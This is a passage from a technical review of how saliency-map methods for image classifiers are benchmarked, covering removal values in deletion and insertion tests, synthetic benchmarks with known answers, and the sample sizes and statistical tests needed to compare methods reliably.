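Evaluators often try to remove the effect of accuracy by testing only images that the network classifies correctly. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), were stricter and kept only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Such filtering can select different kinds of photographs on different datasets. Dropping the errors leaves nearly all of the test photographs for a network with 98% accuracy on cats and dogs, but mainly the easy ones for a network with 40% accuracy on ImageNet.

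### What replaces a removed pixel

Picard and colleagues tested how much the removal value matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using one ResNet50. They tried 11 removal values, including random noise, black, the mean colour, shuffled neighbouring pixels, and versions of the image that keep only some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the removal value. A vision transformer gave equally unstable deletion rankings.

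A linear model shows why this happens. Suppose the output is $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r)$$

and the best deletion order removes the pixels with the largest drops first. If $r$ is zero (black), the drop is $w_i x_i$, which is exactly the score that Input×Gradient gives the pixel. Picard and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE put the pixels of a linear model in the same order, so all four methods get the best possible deletion score with black.

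With grey, a different order is best. Here is an invented image with three pixels:

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Drop with black (0) | Drop with grey (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

Input×Gradient removes the pixels in the order B, A, C, while Integrated Gradients with a grey baseline removes them in the order A, B, C. If $b$ is zero, Input×Gradient has the better deletion score when the evaluator replaces removed pixels with black (1.73 against 1.80), but the worse score when the evaluator replaces them with grey (4.15 against 3.88). Each method scores better than the other when the replacement colour matches the blank image that the method assumes.

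Picard and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best on a linear model when the evaluator adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. Their proof has a sign error. The noise raises a pixel by 0.5 on average, which changes the output by half the pixel's weight, $+w_i/2$. Starting with the largest weights therefore makes the output rise as fast as possible, which is the worst order for deletion, and the reverse order is best. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order for added noise depends only on the weights, while the best order for setting pixels to black also depends on the pixel values.

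Insertion rankings changed much less with the removal value, although they were slightly unstable on the vision transformer. Picard and colleagues don't consider this stability an advantage. They measured how much each altered image differed from the training data and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike that data, while most of the deletion score came from more similar images. In their view, insertion favours methods that make a strange picture look normal in the fewest steps, whatever the removal value.

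Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Møller and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem either. An earlier study of six methods found that this difference gave steadier rankings. Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 removal values, and the ranking still changed. They suspect that the earlier study used only removal values that left much of the image's information in place.

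Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, found similar instability when they replaced removed pixels with black, white or two kinds of random value. For ordinary deletion on ImageNet, Kendall's tau between the rankings for two replacement values was sometimes below 0.2, which means that more than 40% of pairs of methods were in opposite orders. Rankings were much more stable for a version of deletion that removes square patches, where tau was always above 0.85.

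They also compared ImageNet with CIFAR-10, using 2,000 images from each. To account for image size, they divided every image into a 16-by-16 grid, with patches 14 pixels wide on ImageNet and 2 pixels wide on CIFAR-10. The faithfulness rankings still varied greatly between datasets and networks.

Some of that variation may have little to do with explaining the network. Alongside nine real methods, Stassin and colleagues tested three fake ones that ignore the network: random numbers, an edge filter and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. On a measure of whether the class probability keeps rising as the evaluator restores more and more relevant pixels, the blob ranked best on one dataset and worst on another. The position of the objects in the photographs might have helped it on one of them. A method can therefore move from one end of a ranking to the other without using any information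 about the network.

### Black can be neutral for one dataset and evidence for another

MNIST's digits are white strokes on a black background, so blacking out a background pixel changes nothing. In the linear model, $x_i$ and $r$ are both zero for such a pixel, so the drop is zero whatever the weight. In a photograph of a beach, a black patch adds a dark shape that the network may treat as an object.

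Black isn't always neutral on MNIST either. Blacking out the left side of an 8 leaves something like a 3, so the removal adds evidence for another class. Whether a colour is neutral therefore depends on the classes as well as the pictures. Both cats and dogs can have black fur, so a network that only separates cats from dogs probably responds little to it. A network that separates 37 breeds might respond more, since coat colour helps to tell breeds apart. If so, a black patch on the same photograph would be nearly neutral for the first network but informative for the second.

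Image preparation is a further complication, because most pipelines subtract the dataset's mean colour and divide by its standard deviation before passing the image to the network. With the settings that Stassin and colleagues used, a black pixel's red value becomes −2.12 on ImageNet and −2.43 on CIFAR-10, and zero is the average colour. If two evaluators both "replace pixels with zero", one may therefore be using black and the other a brownish grey, depending on whether they do it before or after this normalisation.

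Filling a whole image with the removal value is a simple test of whether that value is neutral. If the value carries no information, the logits should be nearly equal for every class. Picard and colleagues ran this test and found that the network confidently predicted some class for most of the values they tried.

Their solution is to generate a separate blank image for each network. They start with an artificial image and adjust it until the network's second-to-last layer outputs values close to zero, so the final layer receives almost no input. The resulting images looked very different for nine ImageNet networks. For the same degree of strangeness, they removed more information than the usual values did. An evaluator could use the same procedure on two datasets and let the colours differ. That seems fairer than using black for both, although a better blank image doesn't by itself prove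 that the resulting ranking is right.

Using an image generator to fill the gaps can make deletion scores less reliable. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, and a saliency map correctly marks the snow. The evaluator removes it, and the generator fills the gap with more snow to match what remains. The class probability hardly falls, so the correct map gets a bad deletion score. This penalty would be larger on a dataset where backgrounds predict the class than on one where they don't.

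### Deletion and insertion in opposite orders

A change of measure can look just like a change of dataset. These are the rankings of six methods that Nielsen and colleagues got for the ordinary ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Place on deletion | Place on insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 |
| Input×Gradient | 3 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 4 |
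| Plain gradient | 5 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.83. It is −0.89 for the network trained on noisy images and −0.71 for the Bayesian one. Anyone who compared a deletion ranking from one paper with an insertion ranking from another could see an almost complete reversal and wrongly blame the dataset.

Grad-CAM did worse than a random map on deletion, but was the only method to beat the random map on insertion. Its rankings in this table may not apply to Grad-CAM as people normally use it, because Nielsen and colleagues took its maps from the first convolutional layer instead of the last.

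Their own measure, EvalAttAI, adds a tenth of the saliency map to the image instead of removing pixels, repeats this several times, and records how far the network's accuracy falls. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best on CIFAR-10 and on three medical datasets with seven to nine classes. However, the measure is biased toward gradients, because they point in the direction where a small change to the image changes the output fastest. The same method can therefore win on every dataset because of how the measure works, without being the most faithful method.

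Shanklin and colleagues describe three choices an evaluator has to make before two scores are comparable: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into a number. The removal value is part of the first choice. Using probabilities, logits or label changes is part of the second, and averaging is part of the third.

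Two reasonable measures can disagree about a single photograph. In this invented example, a network can recognise a cat from either its ears or its muzzle. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 if either or both are visible, 0.9 if the carpet is visible as well, and 0.1 if neither the ears nor the muzzle is visible. Map A marks the ears and map B marks the carpet.

| Test | Map A (ears) | Map B (carpet) | Better map |
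|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with only the marked region | 0.7 | 0.1 | A (higher is better) |
| Probability without the marked region | 0.9 | 0.7 | B (lower is better) |

Removing the ears has no effect because the muzzle is still there. If the photograph didn't show the muzzle, the probability without the ears would fall to 0.1 and map A would score better on both tests. The two measures should therefore conflict more often on datasets whose photographs contain several separate clues to the class. A new dataset could then change how well the measures agree even if the saliency methods were no better or worse.

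Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine the measure. Their example is a lender's letter refusing someone credit, which US law requires to state the main reasons. A developer looking for a spurious clue in a photo classifier has a different purpose and may need a different measure.

### Layers, patch sizes and other settings

A method's settings may also suit one dataset but not another. One of the most important settings is the network layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network, which is harder.

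Rao and colleagues compared the methods at the same layers. They joined photographs of four different classes into a mosaic and measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell on the correct photograph. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did poorly at the input layer but about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. This was true of VGG11 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Part of the large gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in the Focus study may therefore come from the choice of layer.

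In a second test, Rao and colleagues rebuilt the network so that the score for each photograph could depend only on that photograph. They then put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners of the mosaic, knowing that only one could affect the score the methods had to explain. Grad-CAM marked both, because it averages gradients over the whole mosaic. The gradient methods were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. With the methods applied at their usual layers, Grad-CAM did better on the first test and the gradient methods on the second.

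Smoothing the maps changed the comparison again. On VGG11, heavily blurred Integrated Gradients maps from the input layer beat Grad-CAM's maps from the last layer on the first test. Blurring also helped Input×Gradient on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18. The likely reason is that ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which centres a layer's signals on zero and so scrambles which contributions count as positive. When Rao and colleagues tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped.

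The resolution of the last layer can also differ between datasets. A standard ResNet shrinks an image by a factor of 32 before its final classification step. A photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a 7-by-7 grid, but a CIFAR image would become a single cell, and Grad-CAM could not show location. Networks for small images usually shrink them less, so "Grad-CAM at the last layer" can mean a coarse map on one dataset and a fairly detailed one on another.

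Occlusion has a similar problem with patch size. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) placed a tennis ball on a black image 224 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because hiding such a small part of the ball hardly changed the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches marked an area bigger than the ball. A patch size chosen for close-ups of cats could therefore do badly on photographs with small, distant objects, and Occlusion would drop in the ranking even though the method had not changed.

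They also measured how sensitive seven methods were to their settings, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks. For LIME, changing the number of image patches made the average insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed did. For Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small area that removes the class when blurred, the ratio was 74 for the number of search steps and 16.6 for the strength of the blur.

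These ratios show that repeating a method with new seeds can badly understate the uncertainty in its score. For example, the margin of error that Petsiuk and colleagues gave for RISE leaves out the effect of its settings. But we can't tell from the ratios whether the settings would change a ranking, because the effect of the seed may be tiny once an evaluator averages over 1,735 photographs.

### Tasks with a known answer

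To separate the task from other factors, some researchers make their own images and decide which parts the network has to use. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as a dog onto photographs of scenes. They labelled the same images both by object and by scene, and trained one network on each set of labels. The object should matter much more to the first network than to the second.

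Removing the object raised the scene network's confidence in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly and left it roughly unchanged in the rest. The object had only been covering useful parts of the scene, so a good saliency map should assign less relevance to the object than to the scene pixels it covers.

Yang and Kim tested six methods that score pixels and one that scores broader concepts. Some methods were more likely than others to mark objects that didn't matter, and the ranking changed with the measure. One measure compares a method's maps for the object network with its maps for the scene network, so each method gets a single score for both tasks. That score can't show whether the methods rank differently on the two tasks.

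Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, controlled how many parts of an image the network needed. Their images had a black background and up to three white shapes in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. All seven tasks had two classes. In the simplest task, the class depended only on whether the large box was there. In one of the harder tasks, the large box decided what the network had to look at next:

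- If the large box was present, the class depended on whether the small box was present too.
- If the large box was absent, the class depended on the letter.

They confirmed that the trained network followed the rule for every combination of shapes, then measured the share of each map's relevance that fell on the right shapes. A share above 0.5 counted as a success.

All ten methods did worse on the harder tasks, some more than others. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT did well on the simple tasks and stayed just above 0.5 on the hard ones. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP did reasonably well on the simple tasks but dropped more. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution were weak throughout. The broad groups therefore kept their order while the gaps between them changed, much as in the comparison of Dogs vs. Cats with ImageNet, but here the number of classes could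 not have caused the change.

Scores also depended on the mix of images within a task. In the harder task, most methods succeeded on images with only the small box, but all of them failed on images with only the large box or with both. Even on the simple tasks, adding a shape unrelated to the class drew relevance away from the right shape. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below 0.5, even on the simple tasks. A cluttered dataset can therefore lower the scores even when the network has learned the same rule.

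A third benchmark varied the task, the background and the network. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, in images 64 pixels wide. They made 40,000 images for each version of these four tasks:

| Task | What separates the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | the same two shapes, multiplied into the background |
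| Moving shapes | a T or an L in any position and any of four rotations |
| XOR | both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they are both bright or both dark, or one of each |

The backgrounds were plain noise, smoothed noise or grey ImageNet photographs. The networks were a linear classifier (for the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional one. Clark and colleagues ran 16 saliency methods and measured how well the maps matched the position of the shapes.

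The results varied so much across tasks and networks that the study did not name a best method. The clearest example is PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which learn the typical signal for each class from the data. They were best on the XOR task, where the shapes never move, but did worse when the shapes could appear anywhere. With smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that ignores the network beat nearly every method on both the moving shapes and the XOR task. Every task had two classes, so the number of classes can't explain these differences.

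The benchmark also shows how hard it is to hold accuracy constant. Clark and colleagues adjusted the visibility of the shapes until the networks reached at least 80% accuracy. On plain noise, the shape needed a weight of 0.03 in the linear task but 0.575 when it could move. The moving shapes were therefore far easier to see, which may have helped the saliency methods too. Accuracy still wasn't equal, since the fully connected network reached 89% on the moving shapes and the convolutional one reached 100%.

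Clark and colleagues' definition of a correct map is also open to dispute. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. A good network subtracts the second from the first to recover the signal. The second pixel carries no information about the class by itself, so Clark and colleagues count it as an error if a map marks it. But the network uses that pixel, so a faithful map arguably should mark it. Smoothed noise creates many such pixels, so the low scores on those backgrounds may partly reflect this definition.

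More generally, a method's rank on artificial tasks may also not carry over to photographs. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues modified existing datasets so that the right answer was known. This gives less control than using boxes and tetrominoes, but makes it more certain that the ranking carries over.

### How to change only the number of classes

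None of these benchmarks changes the number of classes while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this with one ImageNet network and one set of photographs by merging the 1,000 classes into two groups. The network's weights would stay the same, and the evaluator would add up the class probabilities in each group.

The earlier example of two similar dog breeds shows what might happen. The ear shape supports only the correct breed, while the general dog features support both equally. This time, we keep the same logits but merge the two breeds into one class, "dog", and the other 998 classes into another, "not dog".

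| Evidence removed | Probability of the correct breed (1,000 classes) | Probability of "dog" (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.876 | 0.995 |
| Ear shape | 0.260 | 0.968 |
| General dog features | 0.795 | 0.902 |

When the thousand classes are merged into two, what matters most changes from the ear shape to the general dog features. A method that always marks the ears first would therefore win before the merger and lose after it, even though the photograph and the network are the same.

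The evaluator could then separate two effects. They could keep the maps for the breed and change only the score to see how much the scoring alone reorders the methods. They could also make new maps for "dog" to see whether the methods adapt to the new question. A method that adapts well could keep its rank even though the right answer has changed.

Groups of unequal size would bring back the problem of a network that leans towards one class. If 100 dog classes form one group and 5 cat classes form the other, a blank image with equal logits gets a probability of 100/105, or 0.95, for "dog". Two groups of 500 would avoid this. The evaluator could also compare sensible groups with random ones. Random groups would often separate similar breeds, so any difference between the two results would show how much of the result depends on similar classes and how much on the number of classes.

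Merging the outputs does not account for the different features a network may learn when trained on two classes instead of a thousand. To include this effect, researchers could train new networks on the same photographs with 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 labels. They would need several training runs for each number of labels, because the ranking might also differ between runs with identical labels. If rankings from 2-label and 1,000-label networks agreed as well as rankings from two 1,000-label networks, the experiment would give no evidence that class count affects the ranking.

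The photographs should be ones that all the networks classify correctly, and the methods' settings should stay fixed. To treat the networks fairly, the comparison would have to fill the removed pixels with several different values, since black may be neutral for some networks and informative for others. A change in ranking that appeared with only one of those values would be weak evidence that the number of classes affects the ranking.

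## How many images does a comparison need?

A few hundred images can be enough to tell the best saliency methods from the worst, but it can take several thousand to distinguish two methods whose average scores differ by 0.01. By that standard, chance could explain LRP's lead over Grad-CAM on Dogs vs. Cats in the Focus study, but not Grad-CAM's lead on ImageNet with two of the three networks.

### The error in an average

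Two evaluators who draw different photographs from the same dataset will get different average scores for the same method. The standard error is the typical size of the error that this causes:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores for single images, and $n$ is the number of images. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. About 95% of the time, the average score lies within two standard errors of the average over an unlimited supply of similar photographs.

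A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic for insertion scores. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the medical benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, the standard deviations on ImageNet run from 0.14 to 0.25 with ResNet-50. Deletion scores vary less there, with standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.14. At 0.2, the sample sizes in common use give these errors:

| Images | Example | Standard error |
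|---|---|---|
| 200 mosaics | Arias-Duart and colleagues, Dogs vs. Cats | 0.014 |
| 256 | Gevaert and colleagues | 0.013 |
| 500 | *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | Møller and colleagues | 0.006 |
| 1,735 | Bansal and colleagues | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | the largest sets in the medical benchmark | 0.003 |

### Why it helps to use the same images

Evaluators usually run all their methods on the same images. A hard photograph tends to lower every method's insertion score, and this shared effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one method's score from the other's, image by image. Here is an invented example:

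| Image | Method A | Method B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

B leads by 0.05 on average. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.30, but the differences between the two methods' scores on each image have a standard deviation of only 0.01. If we treat the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error of the lead is 0.24, and B's lead looks like noise. If we use the differences, the standard error is 0.006.

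In general, the standard deviation of the differences, $s_d$, depends on the correlation $r$ between the two methods' scores:

$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B$$

If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.2, $s_d$ is 0.28 with no correlation, 0.20 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.09 with a correlation of 0.9.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured such correlations on CIFAR-10. For a form of deletion, the average correlation between pairs of saliency methods was 0.47 to 0.67, depending on the number of pixels changed and what replaced them. These are rank correlations, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest pairing cuts the number of images needed by about half to two thirds.

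Papers usually report each method's mean score, sometimes with its standard deviation, but rarely report the standard deviation of the differences between two methods' scores on the same images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about tests of language models, recommends publishing the pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations between scores. With those numbers, a reader could compare any pair of saliency methods without rerunning the experiment.

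### Checking the Focus results

Arias-Duart and colleagues published standard deviations for each method, so we can calculate standard errors as if the methods had run on separate mosaics. Researchers usually call a lead statistically significant only if it is at least about two standard errors.

| Dataset and network | Leader of the two | Lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
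| Dogs vs. Cats, AlexNet | LRP | 0.0129 | 0.0096 | 1.3 |
| Dogs vs. Cats, VGG16 | LRP | 0.0080 | 0.0074 | 1.1 |
| Dogs vs. Cats, ResNet-18 | LRP | 0.0016 | 0.0075 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | Grad-CAM | 0.0521 | 0.0019 | 28 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.0512 | 0.0014 | 35 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | LRP | 0.0022 | 0.0014 | 1.6 |

None of LRP's leads reaches two standard errors. On Dogs vs. Cats with VGG16, LIME leads Grad-CAM by 3.3 standard errors but leads LRP by only 2.1. LIME has no ImageNet score for comparison.

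The evidence that the gap between LRP and Grad-CAM changed is much stronger than the evidence that the winner changed. LRP's gain on Grad-CAM between ImageNet and Dogs vs. Cats is about 7 standard errors on AlexNet and 8 on VGG16, with almost no change on ResNet-18. So LRP caught up with Grad-CAM on two networks, but 200 mosaics are too few to tell whether it did better than Grad-CAM.

Comparing the two methods' scores mosaic by mosaic could change this conclusion for AlexNet and VGG16. LRP's lead would pass the usual significance threshold on AlexNet if the paired scores had a correlation above about 0.54, and on VGG16 if it were above about 0.76. On ResNet-18, no correlation would be high enough, because LRP's scores vary about three times as much as Grad-CAM's, and most of that variation would remain after subtracting one score from the other.

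Reusing photographs, by contrast, could make the true standard error larger than the formula gives, because mosaics that share a photograph are not independent. The 10,000 ImageNet mosaics have 40,000 places to fill, and a photograph may appear in more than one. If the 200 Dogs vs. Cats mosaics held only as much information as 100 independent ones, LIME's lead over Grad-CAM would drop from 3.3 standard errors to 2.4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors for a similar problem, in which test questions come in related groups. Using each photograph only once would avoid this dependence.

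### The medical images

On BreastMNIST, which has at most 156 usable images, Blur IG has the best insertion score with ResNet-50, at 0.880. Blur IG is a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. Random Direction IG, which follows random paths instead of a straight line from black, is second with 0.868. The 0.012 lead is smaller than its unpaired standard error of 0.015. Occlusion, IG-IDGI (another variant of Integrated Gradients) and the plain gradient are also within two standard errors of first place, so any of the top five methods might really be the best.

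Grad-CAM's last place, however, is clear even with 156 images, since it scores more than 10 standard errors below the next-lowest method, SmoothGrad. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM leads SmoothGrad by about 16 standard errors, assuming all 5,000 images were counted. The reversal in Grad-CAM's insertion rank is therefore not due to chance in which images were sampled.

### How many images for a given gap?

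An evaluator can estimate the number of images before starting. For a paired comparison of two methods, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, s_d^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the true gap the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the methods are equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

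If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, an evaluator needs about 785 images for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02, and about 3,140 for a gap of 0.01. With 256 images, the smallest gap the evaluator has the same chance of detecting is 0.035. If LRP's true leads on Dogs vs. Cats were equal to the observed ones, confirming them without pairing would take about 870 mosaics on AlexNet, 1,350 on VGG16 and 35,000 on ResNet-18.

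Møller and colleagues ranked NEMt above RISE by 0.001. At the same standard deviation, detecting a gap that small would take 314,000 images, over six times the size of the ImageNet validation set. Even with a standard deviation of only 0.05, it would take almost 20,000.

A ranking makes many comparisons at once. Fourteen methods form 91 pairs. If all 14 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce four or five false alarms on average. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. This raises the number of images, again for a standard deviation of 0.2:

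| Methods | Pairs | Images for a gap of 0.02 | Images for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,330 | 5,320 |
| 7 | 21 | 1,510 | 6,020 |
| 14 | 91 | 1,850 | 7,390 |

The number of images needed grows slowly with the number of pairs compared. Going from one pair to 91 multiplies it by about 2.4, while halving the gap between two methods multiplies it by four. Holm's correction is less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of pairs, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for language-model tests that applies such corrections across every pair, including those a researcher might not plan to report.

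*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) did this for seven saliency methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a ResNet-18 that separated melanoma from everything else. The score was how well each map overlapped with an outline of the lesion, so it measured location instead of faithfulness. XRAI came first, clearly ahead of LIME in second place. But SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, in third place, was not significantly ahead of Grad-CAM in fourth, nor was Blur IG in fifth significantly ahead of Guided IG in sixth.

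A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) warns that the test may have had too few cases.

### What an average hides

An averaged deletion curve can slope gently even if the curve for each image is steep. If the probability drops suddenly from 1 to 0 after 10% of the pixels are deleted from one image, 40% from another and 70% from a third, the average falls in three smaller steps. With hundreds of images, the steps blend into a smooth slope.

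Real curves for single images are also jagged, and averaging smooths out the jumps. Nieradzik and colleagues found that the probability moved in the expected direction, or stayed level, in only 65% of steps for deletion and 67% for insertion into a black image.

A method can have a significantly better average score and still win on only slightly more than half of the images. If the per-image differences between two methods follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the better method wins on 54% of images. With 785 images, this difference in averages would usually be statistically significant.

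Tomsett and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and scored saliency maps for all 10,000 test images. They compared the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge detector, which ignores the network. To score each map, they changed up to 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels one at a time, replacing each with either the dataset's mean colour or a random colour.

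Like Gevaert and colleagues, they used Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) to measure how well the rankings for single images agreed. These are the values after 100 pixels:

| Removal order and replacement | With the edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, mean colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Most relevant first, random colour | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, mean colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
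| Least relevant first, random colour | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and all of these are well below that. Agreement was even lower when fewer pixels had been removed. For example, alpha was only 0.19 after the 20 most relevant pixels were replaced with the mean colour.

A method's average score reliably predicts its average over a large new sample of similar images, but not its score on a single image. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to how well methods will do on future test images, but their confidence intervals for the averages were so narrow that they were barely visible on the plots. Another 10,000 similar images would therefore probably put most of the methods in the same order. The order depended more on which colour replaced the removed pixels. When the most relevant pixels were removed first,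 Input×Gradient ranked first with the mean colour and DeepSHAP with random colours.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* repeated the reliability test on Focus mosaics and found much better agreement. With ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on ImageNet. With VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6 on every dataset. But alpha also depends on which methods the researcher includes. The edge detector raised it in several of the CIFAR-10 tests because it ranked in a similar place on most images, and the Focus comparison includes Integrated Gradients, which performs close to chance. Alpha can be high because the same methods rank poorly on most images, even if the best method varies from image to image.

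*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) applies similar reliability tests to methods that explain a model's uncertainty, using 100 random samples in each of several rounds.

Sometimes which method scores higher depends on a visible property of the image. In Aksoy's skin study, Blur IG ranked second on small lesions but sixth on large ones, while Grad-CAM ranked sixth on small lesions and third on large ones. Over all 500 images, Grad-CAM scored higher, 0.115 to 0.098. If half the lesions had been small, a quarter medium and a quarter large, Blur IG would have scored higher, 0.098 to 0.091. More images with the original mix of sizes would make Grad-CAM's overall lead more certain, but wouldn't make Grad-CAM the right choice for a clinic that sees mostly small lesions.

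Splitting the images into groups also leaves fewer in each. Aksoy had only 133 small lesions, and XRAI's lead over Blur IG on them was 0.010, with an unpaired standard error of 0.008. That lead could be chance, though Aksoy writes that XRAI substantially outperformed all the other methods on small lesions.

### Chance shifts in the mix of classes

The mix of classes matters most when a two-class network leans towards one class. In this invented example, that class is "cat", and method A has the better (lower) deletion score on both animals:

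| Test photographs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Dogs only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50% cats | 0.625 | 0.680 |
| 60% cats | 0.690 | 0.736 |

Going from 50% to 60% cats raises A's score by 0.065 but changes the gap between the methods by only 0.009. Within one paper, A scores better than B with either mix. But if one paper tests A on 60% cats and another tests B on 50%, A's 0.690 looks worse than B's 0.680. Anyone who copies a competitor's score from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method risks making this mistake.

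In a random sample of 100 photographs from a dataset that is half cats, the share of cats typically differs from 50% by 5 percentage points, so 60% would be unusual but possible. With 1,000 photographs, the typical difference is 1.6 points. Drawing equal numbers from each class keeps the share at exactly 50%.

The effect isn't limited to two classes. Tomsett and colleagues found that all their scores depended on the class, and frogs generally scored better than other classes on the most-relevant-first test. The scores also depended on the network's confidence. When they kept only the 1,600 images that the network classified with less confidence, Input×Gradient and DeepSHAP went from worse than random to better than random on the least-relevant-first test.

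### One image per class or 500?

A sample of 1,000 photographs, split evenly across classes, has 500 per class on Dogs vs. Cats but only one per class on ImageNet. With 500 per class and a standard deviation of 0.2, each class average has a standard error of 0.009, so the evaluator can check whether a method that wins on cats also wins on dogs. On ImageNet, the evaluator can learn almost nothing about a class from its one photograph. Getting 500 for every ImageNet class would take 500,000 photographs, ten times as many as the validation set contains.

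ImageNet has the advantage if the evaluator wants to generalise to new classes. The gap between two methods may vary from class to class, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, and from image to image within a class, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. For $C$ classes and $n$ images in total, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}}$$

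With invented values of 0.10 for $\sigma_c$ and 0.17 for $\sigma_w$, a thousand ImageNet photographs give an error of 0.006, while a thousand photographs of cats and dogs give 0.071. More photographs of cats and dogs would barely reduce the error, because nearly all of it comes from having only two classes. For someone who cares only about cats and dogs, the first term disappears and the error is 0.005.

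### Does a ranking agree with itself?

Rankings from two datasets may differ partly because each has too few images. Nieradzik and colleagues compared deletion rankings across 15 combinations of dataset and network and got an average Kendall's tau of 0.24. That agreement looks weak, but to judge how weak, we need to know how well rankings would agree if they came from different sets of images in the same dataset, using the same network.

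A simple control is to split one dataset in half at random, rank the methods on each half, correlate the two rankings, and average the correlation over many such splits. If rankings from two halves of ImageNet correlate at 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 between rankings from ImageNet and Dogs vs. Cats is no evidence that the dataset matters. *BenchBrowser* (2026) ran a similar control for language-model tests by comparing rankings from two separate samples of the same benchmark. Most rankings were stable, which helped rule out small samples as the reason for low agreement elsewhere.

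Half a dataset gives a noisier ranking than the whole, so the split-half correlation $r$ is too pessimistic. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents in half 1,000 times and corrected for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability $R$ of the full sample:

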